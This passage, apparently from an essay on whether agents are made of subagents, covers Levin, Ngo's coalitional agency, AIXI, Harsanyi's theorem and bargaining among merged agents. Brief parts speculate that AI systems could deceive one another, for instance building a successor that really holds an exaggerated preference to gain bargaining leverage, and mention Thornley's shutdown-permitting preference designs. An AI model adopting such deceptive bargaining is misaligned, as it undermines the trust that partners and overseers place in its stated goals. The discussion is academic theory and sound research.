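Levin's graded view of agency offers another way out of the regress. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which sets out his framework, calls it hopeless to look for a clear boundary between true cognition and behaviour that merely resembles it. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* places all systems on a continuum by degree of autonomy. Both papers use William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means.

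Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Levin's laboratory scrambled the positions of the facial organs in tadpoles of the African frog *Xenopus laevis*. As the animals matured, the organs moved along unusual routes and ended up roughly where they belong in an adult frog. A fixed list of movements would have produced a scrambled face, so it helps to describe the tissue as having a target shape. The cells stop dividing and specialising when the face is complete, though no cell has direct information about when that is. The goal belongs to the tissue, so this is an example of emergent agency. The experiment doesn't show that the individual cells have goals of their own.

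The idea that parts always have only slightly less agency than the whole is hard to sustain. There are six steps from a person down to an atom, passing through organs, tissues, cells, organelles and molecules. If an atom has no agency, the average drop per step is a sixth of the person's agency. The drops can all be small only if there are many more levels or if atoms also have substantial agency.

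The agency score also doesn't always fall from whole to part. A kidney seems less like an independent agent than one of its cells does. People in a stampede can each weigh many goals, but the stampede does little except move. A single score may be the wrong measure. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) distinguishes autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, and arranges systems in a partial order instead of a single ranking. In a partial order, some pairs may have no ranking, so it may not make sense to say that a part has slightly less agency than the whole.

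In *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) reach a similar position by elimination. They argue that interactions among parts best explain intelligent behaviour in animal groups, multicellular bodies, brains, small groups of people, cultures and evolution, and they ask what is then left for "individual intelligence" to describe. They regard the difference between an individual and a collective as a matter of how much the parts depend on one another, with the human brain at one extreme.

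This is a case for the explanation claim, that the best way to understand an agent is through its parts, but it gives little support to the subagent claim. One example from Falandays and colleagues is an artificial network in which each node regulates its activity to stay near a target level. A node with too much activity releases a spike, and its neighbours can use the energy. When the network received words from an artificial grammar, its activity came to reflect the word, its grammatical class and its position in the sentence. When the words stopped, the network's activity resembled its response to the most likely next word. Each node is little more than a thermostat with an adjustable setting, although Falandays and colleagues describe the nodes as acting only in the interest of their own survival.

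Their survey also leaves out the hardest cases. They argue against viewing the brain as a computer in which neurons supply representations to a central executive, but they say that if this view were accurate, it would be understandable to treat the brain as an individual intelligence. Engineers can build machines that work this way, so the elimination is incomplete unless it covers those machines too.

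The parts of a mind can negotiate only if they can represent an offer and keep an agreement. A part with very little agency might be unable to do either, although degrees of agency may well be the right way to think about cells.

### Agency relative to a frame

Whether something is an agent may depend partly on who is describing it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

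- Boundary: Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program, we could include the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- Source of action: whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it had that goal. More generally, if a system values every outcome at zero, all its options are equally good, so this set of values fits any behaviour.
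- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. *Agency in Physics* (2020) presents the related view that agency is a way of describing events that leaves out some of the physical links between them. When physicists write in a textbook that a gas heats up if we compress it, they treat the compression as our free choice and ignore the physical events that led us to push the piston. On this view, a description that included all those links would contain no agents at any level.

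This view makes it easy to stop dividing agents into smaller agents. We can describe a person as an agent, then change frames and describe the neurons as machinery. But then the claim that agents are made of subagents depends partly on our choice of frame, since with a loose enough frame we could describe even a rock as containing agents.

The regress also ends if we keep our standards fixed. We have to move the boundary to examine a part, but if we leave the other three choices alone, some smallest system will meet the conditions and none of its parts will. To find agents below it, we would have to keep lowering the standards, so "agent" would mean something different at each step.

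Even if agency depends on the frame, some frames can be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, as Dennett does. On that approach, a part is a subagent if treating it as one improves our predictions, and many parts will not meet that criterion.

### Where Ngo stops dividing

Ngo's requirement that a subagent have situational awareness, which *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports second-hand, is a stricter cut-off. In a public exchange, he described the end point slightly differently, agreeing that division eventually reaches agents whose domains are so simple that they have little need to form new concepts. One example is a subagent that picks up a cup and whose concerns last about a second. Ngo is willing to call it a utility maximiser that scores 1 for picking up the cup in that second, 0 for failing to, and −10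 for knocking it over. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of knocking the cup over, reaching has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it reaches. If the risk of a spill rises to 10 per cent with the same chance of success, the expected utility falls to −0.1, so it does better to keep still and score 0.

The two descriptions are hard to combine. A cup-grasper has no knowledge of its place in the wider world, so it fails the situational awareness test, and an agent built only from cup-graspers and shape-recognisers would have no subagents. If we drop the test and count the cup-grasper as an agent, it is an agent not made of smaller agents. Ngo is therefore best read as claiming only that agents which have to form new concepts across many domains consist of subagents. The regress is not an objection to that claim, which depends on which kinds of design are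 workable.

### A language model in a loop

Some alignment researchers divide agency into four features: goals, the capacity to act, situational awareness and planning. Someone making tea wants a cup, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and works out that the next step is to go downstairs. These features are hard to separate in a person, but they can come from different sources. A publicly traded firm, considered only as a legal entity, has the goal of maximising shareholder value, and its board does much of the planning. For a patient in a coma, a doctor can supply everything except the goals by trying to do what the patient would have wanted.

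A simple AI system could buy train tickets in the following way. A text file contains its goal, which is to buy the cheapest ticket to Leeds for a train that arrives before noon on Friday. A short program sends this goal to a language model, along with a memory file and a list of available tools. The model replies with an action, such as searching Friday's timetable. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the memory file, and sends everything to the model again. This continues until the system has bought a ticket.

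| Part | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Goal file | The goal |
| Timetable search and payment tools | The capacity to act |
| Memory file | Situational awareness about this task |
| Language model | Planning, and general knowledge of the world |
| Looping program | Communication between the other parts |

The whole system is an agent by the predictive standard. We can predict that it will pay more for an earlier train if the cheapest one arrives at 12.20, and that it will probably try again if the first payment fails. Treating the goal file or the payment tool as an agent doesn't help us predict anything.

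The language model is a harder case, because it returns a sensible action each time the program gives it a goal and a description of the situation. One could say that the model is the agent, and that it uses the files as notes and the tools to act. But if we replace the goal file with one that asks for the most scenic route, the model plans for that instead. In this respect it resembles a navigation app, which finds a route to any destination without wanting to go there. People can also plan for goals they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in.

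The model could still have goals of its own. The researchers who propose the four features concede that it may be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some. One sign would be that the model steered towards the same outcome whatever the goal file said. The ticket system would then contain a subagent, but only one, so it would have no other subagent to bargain with. We would also have to ask again whether the model itself had agents as parts.

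### AIXI

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, treats each as a hypothesis about the world, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then scores a plan π as follows:

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × R(π, *q*)

The sum runs over the programs *q* that fit the observations. ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, and R(π, *q*) is the total reward the plan π would earn over some fixed period if *q* were the true world. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI follows the plan with the highest score.

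No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no general method can determine what every program would eventually do. But a rough approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW has learned a variety of simple games from scratch. Its beliefs are a probability distribution, and its goal comes from a separate reward signal. The programs in AIXI's sum compete in the sense that evidence eliminates some and favours others, but they only make predictions, and all the preferences about what happens are in R.

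A defender of AIXI used these examples against Ngo, along with an ordinary chess engine that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula. The defender granted that useful agents might include subagents, especially if limited heuristics count, but argued that these subagents would exist to help the whole form beliefs and pursue goals, so further optimisation should turn them into mere mechanical parts. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, each with a specialised job and none able to live alone. It acts so much like a single animal that knowing about its members hardly helps predict what it will do.

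Ngo replied that only a nearly perfect planner can safely ignore dissent. The chess program Stockfish will make moves that violate every human intuition about chess, because it has calculated enough lines to predict reliably that they work. A weaker planner should let another part object to a clever plan because that part's own heuristics predict failure, even when it can't follow the reasoning. Forcing all the parts to share one set of concepts would lose information, much as merging political factions does. He expects AIXI-like and coalitional agents to become alike in the limit of optimality. But he thinks an agent reaches that limit only when it can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which he thinks is well beyond superintelligence.

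Ngo's argument gives a good reason to keep several models that don't share all their concepts, but those models need not have goals. A component that outputs "plans like this one usually fail" could trigger a veto, just as a smoke detector can stop a lift. It would need only a prediction and a rule for which other components respond to it. To support the restricted claim, Ngo would have to show that such components work better if they also have goals. He acknowledges that the theory needs much more mathematical structure.

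AIXI's defender later became less confident in AIXI. Its method assumes that the true world is among its hypotheses, but an agent that is a small part of the world may be unable to represent all of it. The defender came to doubt that Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities over a fixed set of hypotheses, is a complete theory of intelligence. These doubts didn't amount to accepting coalitional agency, nor should they have, because an ideal planner can be a poor guide to real agents even if those agents aren't coalitions.

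### Adaptable parts without goals

Biology seems to offer another argument that agents are made of agents. Animals often learn from far fewer examples than AI systems need, and their cells and tissues adapt too, not just their brains. In most AI systems, the software adapts while the hardware stays fixed. Bennett argues that these two differences are linked, and proves a theorem he calls the Law of the Stack.

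The theorem describes a system as a stack of layers. Each layer has a finite vocabulary of conditions that can be true or false, and a policy that requires some of them to be true. A completion of the policy is any set of conditions that can all be true together, including the required ones. Bennett calls a policy weak if it has many completions, since it leaves many options open. Each completion becomes a condition in the vocabulary of the next layer up.

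Let *w* be the number of completions of the lower layer's policy, and let *W* be the number of completions of the weakest policy that succeeds at the upper layer's task. Then:

*W* ≤ 2^*w*

The proof is by counting. The upper layer's vocabulary has at most *w* conditions, because each comes from a completion in the layer below. Every completion of an upper policy is a subset of these conditions, so there are at most 2^*w* completions. Bennett measures the upper layer's adaptability as *W* minus the number of correct outputs for its task, so the limit on *W* also limits adaptability.

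Suppose the lower layer is two valves, with the vocabulary "valve A is open" and "valve B is open". A policy that requires neither valve to be open has four completions: no condition, A alone, B alone, or both. The upper layer then has four conditions and up to 16 statements. If the lower policy requires valve A to be open, only two completions remain, and the upper layer has at most four statements. If it requires both valves to be open, the upper layer has at most two.

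Fixing the valves restricts what the upper layer can do, even though the valves are not agents. The theorem concerns how many options a lower layer leaves open, and a part can leave options open without having goals. Bennett's layers have tasks, but a task only specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs, and an engineer can specify that for a valve. Bennett also cites field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, as a way to move adaptation to lower layers. He grants that software might be agentic while the hardware beneath it is passive.

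The theorem supports Bennett's inference only if the upper layer has already reached its limit. He infers that making that layer more adaptable requires a weaker policy below, but if it could have 16 completions and has five, it can improve without any change to the valves. The limit also grows very quickly. A lower layer with 100 completions allows up to 2^100 (about 10^30) above it, so a fixed processor that can run a vast range of programs may not be much of a constraint. Bennett applies his conclusion to prevailing AI designs, not to all possible AI.

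Bennett describes how parts with goals, unlike passive parts, can carry on when the larger system breaks down. Cells are goal-directed at their own scale, whereas a graphics processor removed from a computer pursues nothing. In Bennett's model, a collective exists only while some policy works for all its parts. If controls from above become so tight that no such policy remains, some parts may still be able to function and carry on without the rest, which he compares to cancer. Reconfigurable circuits can also give the layers above them room to adapt, but they have no goals to pursue if the larger system breaks down.

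## When several agents can combine into one

Courts and companies are agents in the looser sense, but it is harder for a group to be an expected-utility maximiser, with one set of beliefs and one scale of value. If several maximisers can merge into a larger one, the larger one need not contain them as members, and calling it a coalition describes only how it formed. If they can't merge, or would refuse to, a theory of large agents needs a model other than a single maximiser.

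### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard result comes from ethics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem applies to any group that meets three conditions:

- Each member is an expected-utility maximiser.
- The group is an expected-utility maximiser too.
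- The group respects unanimous preferences. If every member thinks one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also thinks it better, the group prefers it. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The gambles have known probabilities, as in roulette, so the members can't disagree about the odds. The group's utility function must then have the form

U = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

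where *u*₁ is the first member's utility function, *w*₁ is a positive weight, and so on for the other members.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the sum comes from by dividing fruit between two people. Suppose that the two, Alice and Bob, both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). For illustration, let an apple have a utility of 0.8 for Alice and a strawberry 0.5 for Bob. The group has its own scale, from 0 when both get coconuts to 1 when both get bananas. Suppose that the group's utility is 0.6 when Alice gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and 0.4 when they get the reverse.

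To find what it is worth to the group to give Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, compare two coin tosses:

- Heads, Alice gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Alice gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Alice gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Alice has the same chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has the same chance of a strawberry. Each is indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, the group has to follow Alice's preferences, so her apple is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the group. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The apple and strawberry together must be worth 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, the weighted sum, for the two tosses to be equally good.

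This argument also shows why the group can't care about fairness. In one toss Alice and Bob are lucky or unlucky together, and in the other exactly one of them is lucky. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto principle the group must be too, even though someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the toss that treats them alike.

The theorem does not determine the weights. They also depend on the units of the utility scales, since doubling all of Alice's utilities and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, review a long dispute over whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities of this kind describe people's choices among gambles and need not measure their welfare. This objection matters a great deal to a utilitarian but less to someone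 predicting what a merged agent will do, who only needs the utilities to describe choices.

A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes the group is a maximiser. Harsanyi showed what a merged maximiser must look like, but not that agents who combine will become a maximiser.

### Alice, Bob and a cake

Ngo thinks the theorem leaves too few options. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so two slices are worth exactly twice as much as one. They merge into a maximiser with weight *w* on Alice's utility and 1 − *w* on Bob's. If Alice gets a share *x* of a single cake, the merged agent's utility is

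*w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *x*)

If *w* is 0.51, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 0.51, an equal split is worth 0.50 and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 0.49, so Alice gets everything. If *w* is 0.49, Bob gets everything. If *w* is exactly 0.5, the agent is indifferent among all divisions, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give the whole cake to either of them.

A maximiser can't prefer tossing a coin for the cake to both of the possible outcomes, even if the toss looks fairer, because it values the toss at the average of the two. In the discussion of Ngo's proposal, one participant offered a counterexample: an agent whose utility is the square of its money prefers an even chance of $0 or $2 to a certain $1, the average of the two prizes. Ngo replied that the agent would still rather have the $2 outright, so it doesn't prefer the gamble to both prizes.

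Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, and no choice of weights can give it that value. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, takes this kind of case as a reason to reject the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same chance of a third gamble. He argues that rational agents should be able to agree in advance to lock in a value such as fairness. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the objection to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond.

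Ngo's critics replied that the example looks bad only because people don't value cake linearly. An agent that did would be happy to gamble. Suppose Alice and Bob can make ten cakes for whichever of them is easier to supply, or eight for the other, and each is equally likely to be easier to supply. If they split their resources equally, each gets five cakes or four, an average of 4.5. If they make cakes only for the person who is easier to supply, each has an even chance of ten cakes or none, an average of five. Both prefer the second arrangement when they merge, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

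The problem disappears with diminishing returns. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights lead to an equal split, because √0.5 + √0.5 is about 1.41, while giving one person the whole cake yields only 1. A small change in the weights produces a moderate change in the division, so raising Alice's weight to 0.6 raises her share to about 69 per cent.

Another participant gave a general argument for merging. Each possible merger is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Alice and Bob should reject a merger if another would be better for both, so they should choose one on the outer edge of the set of points, called the Pareto frontier. Because they can toss coins to choose among mergers, the set has no dents. A straight line can therefore touch the set at any point on the frontier without cutting through it. The slope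 of the line at the chosen merger gives a weight for each agent's expected utility, and that merger maximises the weighted sum of the two.

Each set of weights picks out a single point where the frontier curves, but many points tie where it is flat, as in the case of the single cake. This participant suggested that Alice and Bob could in that case toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become. Ngo objected that Harsanyi's theorem requires one weighted average of utilities, not a lottery over several. But the toss can come before the merger, so the merged agent is a maximiser with fixed weights. I see nothing wrong with this reply as an argument about which outcomes are possible.

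### Whether the members would go through with it

Ngo's main reply is that the members may have trouble bringing the merger about. The only general way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the other agent may lie. If the merged agent will make cakes only for whichever member is easier to supply, each member has a reason to overstate how easy they are to supply. Once Alice learns that she will get no cake, she has a reason to back out. Outsiders can interfere too. A friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheaper ingredients on condition that Alice eats the cakes, and a small discount might redirect all of Bob's resources to her.

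Ngo compares the merger to a marriage. If each partner makes some decisions alone, their choices will sometimes clash, which puts them below the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one partner a dictator who gives due weight to the other's wishes. But the other partner would have to trust the dictator to keep doing so, though the dictator would have little reason to. He thinks this is why people often keep some power for themselves even though this is less efficient, and why countries put up with the waste of democratic competition.

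AI systems may have ways around this that married couples lack. One participant described a proposal from Tim Freeman in which two systems jointly supervise building a successor. Both can check which program it runs, and the original system then shuts down and hands over its resources. Ngo answered that this works only if the program contains an explicit utility function that the other side can read. Nobody can read one off a neural network. Even with a readable program, an agent could claim that it gets very angry without cake, and then build a successor that really does. The inspection would confirm the claim, and the successor would have a stronger bargaining position.

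The participant suggested that advanced systems could infer each other's original goals from records of their training, or find ways to reveal their internals to each other. Ngo doubted that inference would be enough, because more intelligent systems would be better at deceiving as well as at detecting deception. Neither of them had evidence about such systems.

They came closer to agreeing that simple, readable goals make mergers easier. Companies come fairly close to having an explicit goal in shareholder value, and they often buy one another. Ngo also gave the example of royal marriages helping to unite Spain, since a royal family's interests are much simpler than a country's. On this view, a merger depends most on whether others can read an agent's goals. An expected-utility maximiser whose goals are hidden in a neural network might be a worse partner than a less consistent agent with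 obvious goals.

### Members who disagree about the facts

Alice and Bob have so far agreed about the odds. Now suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. They consider a bet in which Alice gets the cake if it rains and Bob gets it if it stays dry. Based on their own probabilities, each expects 0.9 of a cake. An equal split would give each of them 0.5, so both prefer the bet.

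A merged maximiser would have a single probability of rain, *p*, and its expected utility from the bet would be

*w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*)

The bet can be worth more to the merged agent than an equal split, which is worth 0.5. If *w* and *p* are both 0.9, for example, the bet is worth 0.82, but giving Alice the cake regardless of the weather is worth 0.9. The value of the bet is always an average of *w* and 1 − *w*, so the bet is never better than giving the whole cake to the person with the larger weight.

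A variation on the example produces a contradiction. A baker will give Alice an extra slice either if it rains or if it stays dry, and Bob doesn't care which condition applies. Alice would rather have the slice if it rains, so by the Pareto principle the merged agent must prefer that too. If the merged agent values a slice for Alice equally in any weather, it must think rain more likely than not. The baker then makes Bob the same offer. Bob would rather have the slice if it stays dry, so the merged agent must think rain less likely than not. No probability of rain satisfies both requirements.

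Mongin and Pivato present a general version of this result using Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which an agent's preferences determine its probabilities as well as its utilities. Suppose that two people and their group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group respects the Pareto principle, and the two people agree on at least one comparison. Then if the two people have different utilities, they must have identical probabilities. Mongin and Pivato call this an impossibility theorem because there is no reason to expect people with different values to have exactly the same beliefs.

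This problem arises only when people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities. People who differ only in their utilities can merge as Harsanyi described, and people who differ only in their beliefs can merge by averaging their probabilities. If Alice and Bob both wanted only to keep a picnic dry, they could become a single agent that puts the chance of rain at 0.5.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a related result for two agents in 1989, using a weak form of the Pareto principle that applies only when both agents strictly prefer the same option. If the agents differ in both beliefs and utilities, the only preferences that satisfy expected-utility theory and this principle are those of one agent or the other. In the baker's case, the pair could adopt all of Alice's preferences and ignore Bob's slices. Stronger forms rule out even that, because the pair would be indifferent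 whenever Alice was, even if Bob had a preference.

The contradiction arises only if a slice is worth the same in any weather. Otherwise, the merged agent could think rain and dry weather equally likely, but value Alice's cake nine times as much when it rains and Bob's nine times as much when it stays dry. It would then accept the bet and choose correctly in both of the baker's offers. But its probability of rain would be arbitrary, since we could describe the same choices with a different probability and different values. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) found in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* that when utilities vary with the circumstances but an observer can still identify them, two agents can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

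### Weights that follow the evidence

Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, has an answer called negotiable reinforcement learning, a framework that lets the members keep their own beliefs. Each member's influence grows or shrinks according to how well it predicted what happened.

The idea follows from the arithmetic of the bet. Before they see the weather, Alice and Bob choose a plan that maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with each expectation based on that person's own beliefs. We can divide this sum into a part for rain and a part for dry weather. Alice's utility in the rain counts in proportion to her original weight times the probability she gave to rain, and the same is true of Bob. So after an observation *o*, the plan acts as if each member *i* had the weight

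new weight of *i* ∝ *w*ᵢ × P*ᵢ*(*o*)

where P*ᵢ*(*o*) is the probability that the member gave to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, their new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or nine to one. The merged agent gives Alice the cake, as the bet required. If they make the same predictions for three days and it rains on all three, the ratio becomes 729 to one.

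Both members can want this arrangement, because each expects to be the better forecaster. By their own standards, no other plan would give both of them a higher expected utility. But it doesn't produce a maximiser with fixed values and one set of beliefs about the weather. The result is still an agent in the looser sense, provided that an observer can track the changing weights, and its members' predictions remain part of the best explanation of what it does.

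Critch's result doesn't remove the problem of trust. After three days of rain, Bob has almost no influence left and would do better by leaving, so the agreement will last only if something prevents him.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo proposes coalitional agency as a way to deal directly with lying and reneging. He thinks that agents who can't guarantee one another's honesty will look for an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following. His model is two people sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal, since the other person will take the better one.

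Even with this procedure, the cutter can sometimes gain by cutting dishonestly, though each person is still guaranteed at least half the cake by their own standards. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice cares only about size, and Bob cares only about chocolate. If Alice knows what Bob wants, she can cut a piece that contains 51 per cent of the chocolate and no vanilla. Bob will take it, leaving Alice with about three-quarters of the cake instead of the half she would get from an even cut.

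Other simple procedures include giving each subagent sole charge of one type of decision, choosing a subagent at random for each decision, voting between two options, and letting one subagent delegate to another. Ngo suggests that subagents should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. They can't foresee every situation they will face, but a procedure can still apply to the ones they didn't foresee.

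But a procedure such as taking turns has no beliefs or goals, so it is unclear in what sense a coalition that follows one is a single agent. Ngo therefore also works in the opposite direction, starting with the kind of agent that active inference describes, whose beliefs and goals are both predictions. He treats each fairly consistent cluster of these predictions as a subagent, then looks for ways to settle conflicts among the subagents without rewarding exaggeration.

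He proposes a prediction market for beliefs. Subagents buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement proves true, and the price serves as the coalition's probability. A trader who notices inconsistent prices can profit by correcting them. In the discursive dilemma, nobody had a reason to correct the court's contradictory verdicts.

The market can also reproduce Critch's changing weights. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth (Kelly betting). The market price of rain is then 0.5. Alice puts nine-tenths of her money on rain and one-tenth on dry weather, and Bob does the opposite. If it rains, Alice ends up with 0.9 and Bob with 0.1, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. The match is exact here because both use Kelly betting, and traders with other attitudes to risk would bet different amounts. Ngo takes Critch's work as evidence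 that rational agents would tend to bargain their way to some form of prediction market.

Markets are less suitable for choosing actions. A subagent can profit from predicting one part of a complex plan, but to carry the plan out it has to coordinate all the parts. If the coalition adopted whichever plan had the highest claimed value, every subagent would exaggerate. Ngo suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive its reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 10 has no immediate reason to bid more than 10, though one commenter pointed out that it might overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later. If winners pay what they bid, subagents also have a reason to bid less than a plan is worth to them, so the best plan may lose.

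For values, Ngo proposes voting, because no later event can settle a bet on whether a value is correct. He favours a method that Newberry and Ord put forward for moral decisions, in which the chance of choosing an option equals its share of the votes. This encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each gives its own favourite option a utility of 1 and the other's favourite 0. If both vote for their favourites, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both would do better by switching all their votes to a compromise worth 0.7 to each. But he acknowledges that the method also rewards subagents that start from extreme positions to win concessions.

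Ngo's central conjecture is that ideal maximisers bargaining over procedures would, in many cases, arrive at something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. We could then say that the coalition believes what its market prices imply and wants what its votes favour. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

One obstacle is that procedures that work separately can fail when combined. A subagent that has bought shares in "the harvest will fail" has a reason to bid for a plan that ruins the harvest. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that the members can prevent this sort of manipulation, or that they would accept the combination despite it.

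### A contract about pizza

Several subagents might also fail to form a maximiser if each can veto a change, because the group may then have no preference between some options. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that such a group can be stable without maximising any utility function, but he later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members have a reason to sign contracts that turn the group into a maximiser.

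In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities are as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, because John would veto a change to anchovy and David would veto a change back. For similar reasons, they have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

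No utility function fits this pattern. If the lack of a preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other. But both agents prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Preferences with gaps like this are called incomplete.

John and David can do better with a contract. John agrees to accept changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to accept changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each promise moves 0.1 of probability from one topping to the other:

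| Change | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 from mushroom to anchovy | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 from anchovy to pepperoni | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, the chance of mushroom falls by 0.1, and the chance of pepperoni rises by 0.1. Both gain.

The contract must balance the two changes. If David's promise moved 0.3 of probability from anchovy to pepperoni, he would lose 0.3 and gain only 0.2, so he would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery at signing that determines which promises will bind. The expected amount of anchovy falls smoothly as the chance that David's promise binds increases, and rises as the chance that John's promise binds increases, so some pair of chances must leave it unchanged.

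The argument generalises to any finite set of options where the group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The members can always gain from a contract that fills such a gap in the group's preferences. When no such gaps remain, the options fall into tiers that the members can rank from worst to best, and each tier's rank can serve as its utility. This ranks the pizzas but doesn't by itself determine how the pair would choose among gambles, as a full theory of expected utility would.

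Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses:

- A less-preferred pizza may be worth having because someone will exchange it for a better one. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, mushroom becomes valuable. The members should therefore judge each pizza by what it is likely to lead to, and that can change as time runs out or new information arrives.
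- The example assumes that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This makes sense if a designer or evolution shaped their preferences beforehand, but it is odd for two people who plan for themselves.
- John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, and then no contract of this form may appeal to both. Bets or insurance might help, but the argument doesn't cover them.

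Like tossing a coin for the cake, a contract with a lottery can leave a member wanting to back out once the result is known. If the lottery makes only John's promise binding, he has to accept anchovy and gets nothing in return, so he would now like to withdraw even though he was right to sign. The argument therefore works for members who can bind themselves, but is much weaker for those who can't.

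Financial markets offer a partial test. Most economists deny that markets have a representative agent, a single maximiser whose preferences would summarise those of all the traders. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if so, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. People may have overlooked this business. Or the contracts may cost more to design, explain and enforce than they are worth, in which case real groups can keep the gaps in their preferences for a long time.

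### Whether incomplete preferences can last

Wentworth and Lorell were partly responding to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down. Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that incomplete preferences can be stable, because an agent can avoid choosing a worse strategy without completing its preferences.

The usual argument against gaps is that others can exploit them. An agent with the pair's preferences has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, or between anchovy and mushroom. It might therefore trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, ending up with a pizza it likes less than the one it started with. Thornley's answer is a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni, the agent refuses mushroom, so nobody can lead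 it from one to the other. If it had started with anchovy, it could still accept mushroom. Because its choice between anchovy and mushroom depends on its history, no utility function over pizzas alone describes it.

This rule prevents losses, but it doesn't get the agent the extra 0.1 that John and David gain from their contract. For that, the agent has to plan ahead. It can compare whole policies for accepting and refusing offers, and reject any policy that another one beats on both David's scale and John's. In the pizza example, it would then accept the same exchanges that the contract requires. It can do this without forming a general preference for anchovy over mushroom, and with a different series of offers it might choose a policy that favors mushroom over anchovy.

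Much of the disagreement is about what should count as having complete preferences. Within one known series of offers, a careful planner may make the same choices as a maximiser. Across different situations, though, a maximiser would have to rank anchovy and mushroom consistently, while this planner would not. So the contract argument gives good reason to expect foresighted agents to avoid obvious waste, but it doesn't show that they must all end up with a single scale of value.

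### When a pair has a purpose of its own

The heads-or-tails model of collective intent, proposed in response to Kulveit, addresses the question without assuming any bargaining. In this model, two players who both toss coins can each have a purpose while the pair has none, for the same reason that Alice and Bob's merged agent can't prefer tossing a coin for the cake.

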